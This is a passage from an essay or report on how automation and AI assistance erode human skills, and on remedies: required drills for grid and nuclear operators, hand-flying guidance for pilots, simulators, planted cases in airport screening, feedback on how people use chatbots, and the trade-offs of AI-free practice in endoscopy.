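| 13 | 3 | 1 hour | 10 hours |
| 16 | 2 | 1 hour | 15 hours |

If the local hospital has enough fuel to run its generators for eight hours, then from year 13 the company can no longer restore all 30 substations before the fuel runs out. Through year 16, it still deals with single failures as quickly as ever, so its managers see no reason to worry. The last trained person doesn't retire until year 20, so an employer who checks only whether anyone still knows how to do the job will discover the problem too late.

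Even these figures are optimistic, because they assume that all 20 of the original people can be called in and are as good as they used to be. Covering a job around the clock takes at least four full-time people, so only about five of the 20 would be on duty at any moment.

A power company, like the clinics in the expected-error calculation, can borrow staff from its neighbours only if the same fault hasn't hit them too. The San Diego hospitals could send ambulances to other hospitals because those hospitals still had working computers.

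The FAA's technicians illustrate the staffing problem. Their union, PASS (2026), says the agency published a plan in May 2026 to add at least 750 certified technicians by 2030 and to hire replacements before experienced staff retire, so that their expertise isn't lost. The union also says that the agency has made little progress on hiring and that union members took no part in the upgrade that led to the ground stop. The union has an interest in more hiring, but having newcomers work alongside veterans is a sensible way to pass on a skill that people seldom use.

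### What grid and nuclear operators must practise

Some industries have rules that require employers to prepare staff for failures. In North America, NERC sets reliability standards for the main power grid. Under the standards in force in 2025, companies had to train control-room staff every year in restoring the system after a blackout. Field workers with unusual switching tasks in the restoration plan needed at least two hours of training every two years. Regional coordinators had to hold two restoration exercises a year, and companies had to test generators that can start without outside power at least once every three years. Control centres had to show once a year that they could work from their backup arrangements for at least two hours.

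Two hours every two years is very little for skills that can fade within months. The field workers operate switches in their normal jobs, which should slow the loss. The rule on backup centres also has a gap, because a backup that runs the same software as the main centre may fail for the same reason. A company can pass this test even if it has never practised working without the software.

US rules for nuclear plants require much more of each operator. In 2025 control-room operators had to pass a practical test every year and a written examination every two years. To keep their licences active, they had to work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts each quarter. Plants had to hold a full exercise of their emergency plans every two years, with scenarios varied enough that staff couldn't predict them. The Air France crew's simulator training lacked this element of surprise.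 The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has been rewriting its rules since a presidential order in May 2025, so some of these details may change.

Such rules guarantee practice, but a high pass rate doesn't prove that staff would cope with a real emergency. Examiners can test only failures that someone has thought of, and a simulator may not reproduce the confusion of a real failure. Still, an operator who fails a test learns about the weakness before it causes harm in an emergency.

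### Preventing emergencies and designing out takeovers

Supporters of automation can reply that looking only at its failures is misleading. A machine that prevents nine out of ten emergencies reduces accidents unless people become ten times as likely to mishandle the tenth.

Barnett and Reig Torra (2024), in *Airline safety: Still getting better?*, estimate that a passenger's risk of dying on a commercial flight fell from one in 350,000 boardings in 1968–77 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–22. The risk fell nearly fortyfold while automation took over much of the flying. These figures include deaths in accidents where pilots mishandled taking over from the automation, so any harm automation did to pilots' skills was too small to stop flying from becoming much safer.

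It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from automation, because engines, weather forecasts, air traffic control and training improved too. Airbus reports fewer losses of control per flight in jets whose computers guard against stalls than in the previous generation. That comparison is better evidence of automation's effect, although Airbus sells these jets, and the airlines that fly newer aircraft may also be better run. The Air France jet had this protection until its airspeed readings failed.

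The accident-rate argument is weaker in the other two cases. The Ukrainian attackers cut the power using the companies' own remote controls, so automation helped create both the emergency and the need for a manual response. Computers probably prevent many hospital errors every day, but we can't tell from the San Diego figures how that benefit compares with the harm of a month without them.

When people would have only seconds to take over, it may be better to remove the need for a takeover. An autopilot that loses its airspeed readings could hold a safe nose angle and thrust while the pilots work out what has happened, instead of handing over an aircraft near the edge of its limits. The BEA's simulation suggests that Air France 447 would have stayed fairly steady for the first minute even if the pilots had done nothing.

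Leaving the autopilot on would not be enough, because an autopilot that relies on wrong speed readings can steer an aircraft into danger. In two of the 13 earlier cases, an autopilot came back on while two of the speed readings agreed but were both wrong. A safe fallback therefore has to work without the failed part, and engineers have to anticipate the failure to build it.

Westinghouse designed its AP1000 nuclear reactor to keep itself cool for 72 hours after an accident with no action by its operators and no outside electricity. This gives people days instead of minutes to respond, but someone still has to refill the water tanks after three days, and by then the plant may need pumps, fuel and trained staff from elsewhere.

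## Ways of keeping practice and feedback, and what they cost

Employers can restore much of the practice and feedback that automation removes. But most remedies restore only part of the training cycle, and nearly all take up working time.

### Handing the task back

Switching the machine off at planned times lets people again make the judgement, act on it and deal with the results. Bainbridge suggested letting plant operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift. She knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present at night to stop the operators switching the process to manual.

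The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022), a guidance document for US airlines, encourages pilots to fly whole departures and arrivals by hand at least periodically, and perhaps entire flights. The captain decides when to do this, based on the weather, traffic, time of day and crew's experience. Long-haul pilots who share a flight with a relief crew get few turns at the controls, so the FAA wants airlines to make sure these pilots still practise regularly.

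The FAA advises against quotas, such as ten hours of hand-flying a month, unless good evidence supports them. The pilot studies linked recent practice to steadier flying but didn't test how much practice is enough, so they offer little support for a particular quota. If captains choose instead, pilots who feel rusty may be the least willing to fly by hand, much as the chess players on Lichess tended to avoid looking at their losses.

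Europe's aviation safety agency, EASA, is more cautious. Its *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025), a bulletin with no legal force, supports hand-flying in training and "when feasible" on normal flights, but responds to the American guidance by calling for a careful assessment of when pilots should practise on commercial flights. Some European airlines require full automation except during take-off and landing, while others encourage pilots to switch it off whenever possible below a certain altitude. EASA wants airlines to use flight data to track how much less precisely pilots fly by hand, so that they can weigh the loss of precision against the benefit of practice.

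Short periods of manual work may also make people better at supervising a machine. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, tested this in a flight simulation. Participants did two tasks by hand while watching an automated system that monitored the engines. For the first 40 minutes, they were bad at noticing its failures. Some then did the engine task themselves for ten minutes, and afterwards detected significantly more of the automation's failures. Giving the task back only to people who had been monitoring poorly also worked, so an employer would not have to interrupt everyone.

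Ten minutes is hardly long enough to rebuild a lost skill, so the manual period probably renewed people's attention or reminded them what to look for. Even much longer manual periods may not protect performance. The Polish endoscopists did almost half of the study's later examinations without AI, and they still found fewer growths in those examinations than they had before AI was introduced.

### Simulators and unknown faults

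A simulator lets people practise tasks that are too rare or too dangerous to practise at work, and shows them the result at once. Bainbridge thought a very simple simulator could teach the basic behaviour of a plant, and that pictures of the control panel could teach some kinds of fault-finding. Learning to react quickly and accurately requires a realistic simulator, which costs much more.

No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of. Even when engineers have predicted a fault, they may not know how the plant would behave, so the simulator could teach the wrong response. Bainbridge therefore recommended training people in general strategies instead of fixed responses. She thought it ironic that companies trained operators to follow instructions and then relied on them to provide intelligence. A trainer can let people practise these strategies by introducing a fault that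 they don't know about but have enough information to work out.

The FAA is concerned that pilots know many of their hand-flying exercises too well. Pilots practise an approach with one engine shut down so often that a good result may be a poor guide to how they would handle anything else. The FAA suggests adding unexpected tasks, such as flying a visual approach by hand from 20 miles out, without the guidance display, automatic thrust or help from controllers.

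By 2022, US rules also required airline pilots to practise recovering from stalls and flying by hand without reliable airspeed readings, the failure the Air France crew faced. If an airline repeats the same new exercise every year, pilots will soon find it just as familiar as the old ones.

### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

A person can keep making predictions even if a computer makes every decision. The computer shows its answer only after the person has recorded a judgement, preferably as a probability, and later adds the outcome to the record. This prevents the unnoticed drift towards an adviser's estimate that Koehler and Beauregard found, and lets people check their original judgement against the outcome.

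People don't have to do this for every case. The insurance assessor who said 70% when the true rate was 55% could discover her overconfidence by recording her judgements on 50 of the year's 200 claims. With 50 claims, a gap of 15 percentage points would be just over two standard errors. At 20 minutes a claim, this would take about 17 hours a year. To learn to tell genuine claims from false ones, she would need more cases, and would probably need to discuss the ones she got wrong.

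The extra work can also make performance worse. Bainbridge cites a 1980 study by Ephrath in which people did worse with a computer's help because they still made the decisions themselves and then had to check the computer. A busy assessor may type 70% every time. Her resolution would then be zero, but somebody would have to look at her scores to notice.

The evidence for having people judge before they see advice is mostly indirect. Experiments show that the order matters for a single judgement, but they don't show that people who judge first for several years keep more of their skill.

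### Planted cases

Some jobs provide almost no feedback because the thing people are looking for is so rare. An airport screener may never see a real bomb. Many airports therefore use software that adds X-ray images of weapons or explosives to the images of passengers' bags. In *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*, Hofer and Schwaninger describe messages that tell the screener at once whether they found a planted image, missed one, or raised an alarm when there was none.

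In laboratory searches, people miss a much larger share of targets when they know that targets are rare. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including slowing people's responses and adding a second searcher. Only bursts of searches with frequent targets and feedback increased detection, and these also increased false alarms.

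In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) spread the planted cases among the real ones instead. In one of their experiments, 32 students searched screens of letters and shapes for a T or an O. The students found 68.0% of the real targets without planted cases and 75.6% with them, and false alarms did not clearly increase.

The students tended to look first at items that resembled the target they had seen most often in the planted cases, but they did not inspect more of each screen. In another experiment, when every planted target was of one kind, people became no better at finding the other kind. An airport that plants only guns may therefore not help its screeners find explosives. A further test suggested that planted cases help mainly by making targets seem more common, and not through the feedback alone, so they may improve performance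 without teaching people much.

The experiments also used many planted cases. One added 50 to every 250 real cases, which would take a sixth of a worker's time if each case took equally long. A cheaper or simpler method may work as well. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that inserting known cases did not improve the share of cancers found (sensitivity) compared with double screening.

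Planted cases can also measure how well people work, as long as the cases look real. Under EU rules, screeners at many airports who find too few planted threats must retrain and pass a test before they return to work. For *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), 51 screeners rated 600 images of planted threats from one European airport. They judged that 34% had a visible flaw or showed an unrealistic scene, such as a gun lying in plain view on top of a small purse. Screeners at that airport found 88% of planted threats. If that included every unrealistic one, they found only about 82% of the rest.

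Planting errors in a machine's decisions could also make reviewers stop trusting it. Bainbridge warned against artificially making a computer fail more often for this reason. Telling the reviewer straight away that an error was planted should limit the loss of trust. The employer also has to remove every planted error, because any left in could cause a wrong payment.

### Returning outcomes

An employer can send the results of a program's decisions to the people who used to make those decisions. This costs little if the employer already has the records, and it works best when those people also record their own judgements.

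Sending every result as it arrives can backfire when the important events are rare. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search. People searching for rare targets generally demanded more evidence before reporting one. This shift was about one standard deviation larger in studies that told people after every case whether they had been right, though the estimate is very uncertain (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 1.86). This is probably because most of the feedback confirms that there was nothing to find, so people come to expect nothing.

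Planted cases have the opposite effect because most or all of them contain a target. Summaries after a block of cases did not seem to increase the shift either, but the evidence comes from a single publication. Summaries also suit calibration training better than single results do. The western weather offices' weekly error lists and rankings combined single results with summaries.

Some outcomes are expensive to observe. If a bank wants to know whether its program refuses good borrowers, it has to lend to some of the applicants the program would refuse. Suppose it lends to 100 of them, 30 default at an average loss of $1,000, and the other 70 each earn the bank $200. The bank loses $30,000 and earns $14,000, so the information costs $16,000. The bank could then learn whether the program is too strict, and loan officers who had predicted the results could check their own judgement.

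### Showing people how they use an assistant

Chatbots pose a different difficulty because users decide how much practice to give up. Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Against Deskilling*, tested whether feedback would change those decisions. In August 2026 they had 704 people in Britain practise ten fraction problems and then do six more without AI. During practice, most had an assistant that explained how to approach a problem but gave the full answer only if asked.

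After each problem, some people received a short AI-written message about how they had used the assistant and what that meant for their practice. The message also suggested something to notice about their own understanding, but did not tell them to use the assistant less. Others earned ten points for a correct answer if they had asked for no more than guidance, five if they had asked for an intermediate result, and one if they had asked for the full answer. Another group got both the messages and the points.

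| Group | People | Problems on which they asked for the full answer | Correct in practice | Correct in the test without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 146 | Not applicable | 68% | 65% |
| AI only | 137 | 18% | 77% | 62% |
| AI with feedback | 144 | 13% | 79% | 67% |
| AI with points | 138 | 15% | 74% | 58% |
| AI with both | 139 | 10% | 78% | 64% |

Together, the two groups with feedback solved about 66% of the test problems, compared with 60% for the two AI groups without it. Their odds of solving a problem were 1.51 times as high (95% confidence interval 0.98 to 2.33). The difference was statistically significant in the preregistered one-sided test (p = 0.030), but would narrowly have missed significance in a conventional two-sided test. Part of the difference comes from the low score of the group with points alone.

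The feedback brought people's scores close to those of people without AI, but there may have been little harm to repair. People with the assistant alone scored three percentage points below those without it, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Only 39% of them ever asked for a full answer. In Liu and colleagues' experiments on fractions, where the AI did harm unaided performance, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers.

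Feedback seems to have made people less likely to keep asking for full answers. After asking for one, people without feedback asked for the next one about 70% of the time, compared with 56% for people with feedback. Feedback did not make people noticeably better at predicting their test scores or at telling which of their answers were right. The points scheme reduced overall use of the assistant but did not clearly reduce requests for full answers. The points had no cash value, so the experiment doesn't show that real rewards would fail.

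The messages cost little to produce, and people keep full access to the AI. But at work, an employer would have to record how its staff use the assistant. Employees who think their manager will read those records may switch to a private account to hide their AI use.

### Three patients in a thousand

Suppose endoscopists find a growth in 27% of patients without AI and 30% with it, and a clinic does 100 of every 1,000 examinations without AI to keep them in practice. If they used AI for every examination, they would find growths in 300 patients. With 100 done without AI, they would find growths in 270 of the 900 patients examined with AI and 27 of the other 100, or 297 in total. Three more patients would go home with a growth that AI would have helped to find.

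Outages alone would rarely justify this. Suppose that without practice the doctors' unaided detection rate would fall to 22%. Practice would then save 50 patients from a missed growth in every 1,000 examinations done during outages. The AI would have to be out of action about 6% of the time, or roughly three weeks a year, for that to offset the three patients with missed growths in every 1,000 ordinary examinations.

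Practice might also make doctors better on ordinary days, by keeping them in the habit of searching instead of waiting for the AI. This would make up for the detections lost during practice if it raised the detection rate in the other 900 examinations from 30% to about 30.3%. No clinic could confirm an improvement that small from its own records, because it would need about 150,000 examinations with each arrangement for the difference to reach two standard errors.

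Missing some growths by examining patients without AI may be acceptable if the clinic has good reason to expect such a benefit. Many growths would never become cancer, and a later examination may find some of those that would. Hospitals already accept some risk when trainees learn on patients. But the patients examined without AI bear the risk, while most of the benefit goes to others, so the clinic should at least tell them and let them refuse.

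It could also do the AI-free examinations on patients who are less likely to have growths. In the Polish study, doctors found adenomas in 14.8% of patients under 60. If AI improved detection in this group by the same proportion as in the example, doctors would miss growths in one or two patients per 100 examinations without it, instead of three. They would also get about half as much practice at finding growths.

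Simulation seems to avoid the choice. Doctors could search recorded examinations for known growths and learn at once what they had missed, without risk to patients. This would give them practice at spotting growths, the part of the job that the AI takes over. They couldn't practise steering the tube or exposing the lining behind a fold, but they still do both themselves when the AI is on.

However, practising on recordings takes time that doctors could spend examining patients. Ten minutes on each of 100 recordings would take almost 17 hours, enough for 33 half-hour examinations. With AI, doctors would have found growths in about ten of those 33 patients. Unless the doctors had time to spare, practising on full recordings would delay treatment for more people than the examinations without AI would put at risk. One-minute clips would take less than two hours in total and delay treatment for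 about one patient.

Software designers could reduce the conflict further by delaying the AI's boxes for a few seconds. The doctor could try to spot each growth first and soon see what she had missed, and the patient would still have the AI's help. But the camera may have moved on by the time the box appears, so someone would have to test whether the delay causes doctors to miss growths.

### Who pays for practice

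Practice costs the employer money now, while the benefit comes rarely, often years later, and partly to other people. Suppose a hospital could spend $60,000 a year keeping its staff ready to work without computers. If a long outage happens once in 20 years on average, and prepared staff would reduce the damage by $2 million, the expected benefit is $100,000 a year, so the practice is worth paying for.

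But much of that damage falls on patients and on neighbouring hospitals, like those that took in extra patients during the San Diego attack. If the hospital bears only 40% of the damage, the practice saves it $40,000 a year and costs it $60,000. A manager who stays for four years also has about an 81% chance of leaving before any such outage happens, and the programme will then look like a waste of money to their successor.

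Employees have their own reasons to care about their skills. Bainbridge observed that skill gives people status, and that monitoring a machine without being able to take over is boring but carries a lot of responsibility. Employees can also take their skills to another employer, which is a reason for them to want practice and one more reason for their current employer not to pay for it.

Regulators can require every employer to pay for practice, as they do with drills for grid and nuclear operators, so that companies that provide it don't lose business to competitors that don't. A minimum number of hours is easy to enforce, but a pilot could meet a monthly quota by flying familiar approaches in good weather. Testing people on unfamiliar cases without automation would measure the skill the public needs, but somebody has to keep writing new cases.

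Employers have more reason to pay for remedies that are useful straight away. If reviewers record their own judgement before seeing the machine's, the employer can look for the machine's errors where the two disagree. Employers can also use planted cases to learn which reviewers to rely on. An employer might adopt either remedy for these immediate benefits and preserve some skill as a side effect.

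### Choosing which skills to keep

People can't keep up every skill that machines replace. The strongest case is for keeping up those they would need sooner than they could relearn them. If a supplier gives a firm a year's notice before withdrawing its accounting software, and accountants can relearn the work in two months, most of them can let the skill lapse. They would not have that time if a ransomware attack disabled the software without warning. Relearning also requires a teacher, so even the firm with a year's notice should keep a few accountants in practice.

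Practice is a poor use of time where people would have only seconds to respond, or where their original judgement was no better than chance. But some skills matter even if the machine never stops working, because experts need them to supply the correct answers used to check it or because other skills depend on them. The FAA, for example, treats hand-flying as the foundation for a pilot's other technical skills.

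| Skill | When people would need it | A possible arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding an imminent collision on a motorway | Within seconds | Let the car handle it |
| Flying without reliable airspeed readings | Almost at once | Every pilot practises, sometimes without warning |
| Restoring a substation by hand | Within hours | Train enough people for the largest likely failure |
| Calculating depreciation without software | Within weeks, if the firm has notice | Keep a few people who can do it and teach it |
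| Reading X-rays without AI | Regularly, to check the AI | Have a group of specialists read some images unaided |
| Choosing recruits by a method no better than chance | Never | Let it go, but keep track of how recruits do |

Employers also have to decide which part of a skill to practise. The pilots Casner studied kept most of their hand-flying skill but struggled to navigate and diagnose failures. The FAA similarly reports that accidents and incidents show a pattern of hand-flying errors linked to weak mental skills during abnormal events. Switching off the autopilot while the flight computer still plans the route would leave much of that weakness uncorrected.

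Newcomers need a different selection of tasks, because they have no skill to maintain yet. Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues (2026), in *AI as Teammate*, propose sorting each medical trainee's tasks into four kinds. In the first three, AI does a task the trainee lacks the knowledge for, extends what a more expert trainee can do, or supports a trainee who still does the reasoning. Trainees learn the fourth kind, "non-negotiable" tasks, from human experts, because these tasks require human judgement or automating them would do too much harm to the trainee's development.

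The scheme allows a task to change category as the trainee improves, which a rule for a whole year group can't do. But Tsim and colleagues have not tested it, and it relies on trainees to judge their own ability before each task. They cite a study of 157 first-year medical students in which at least 95% overestimated how well they had done with simulated patients. A supervisor who has watched a trainee work without AI can probably judge better than the trainee which tasks are safe to hand over.
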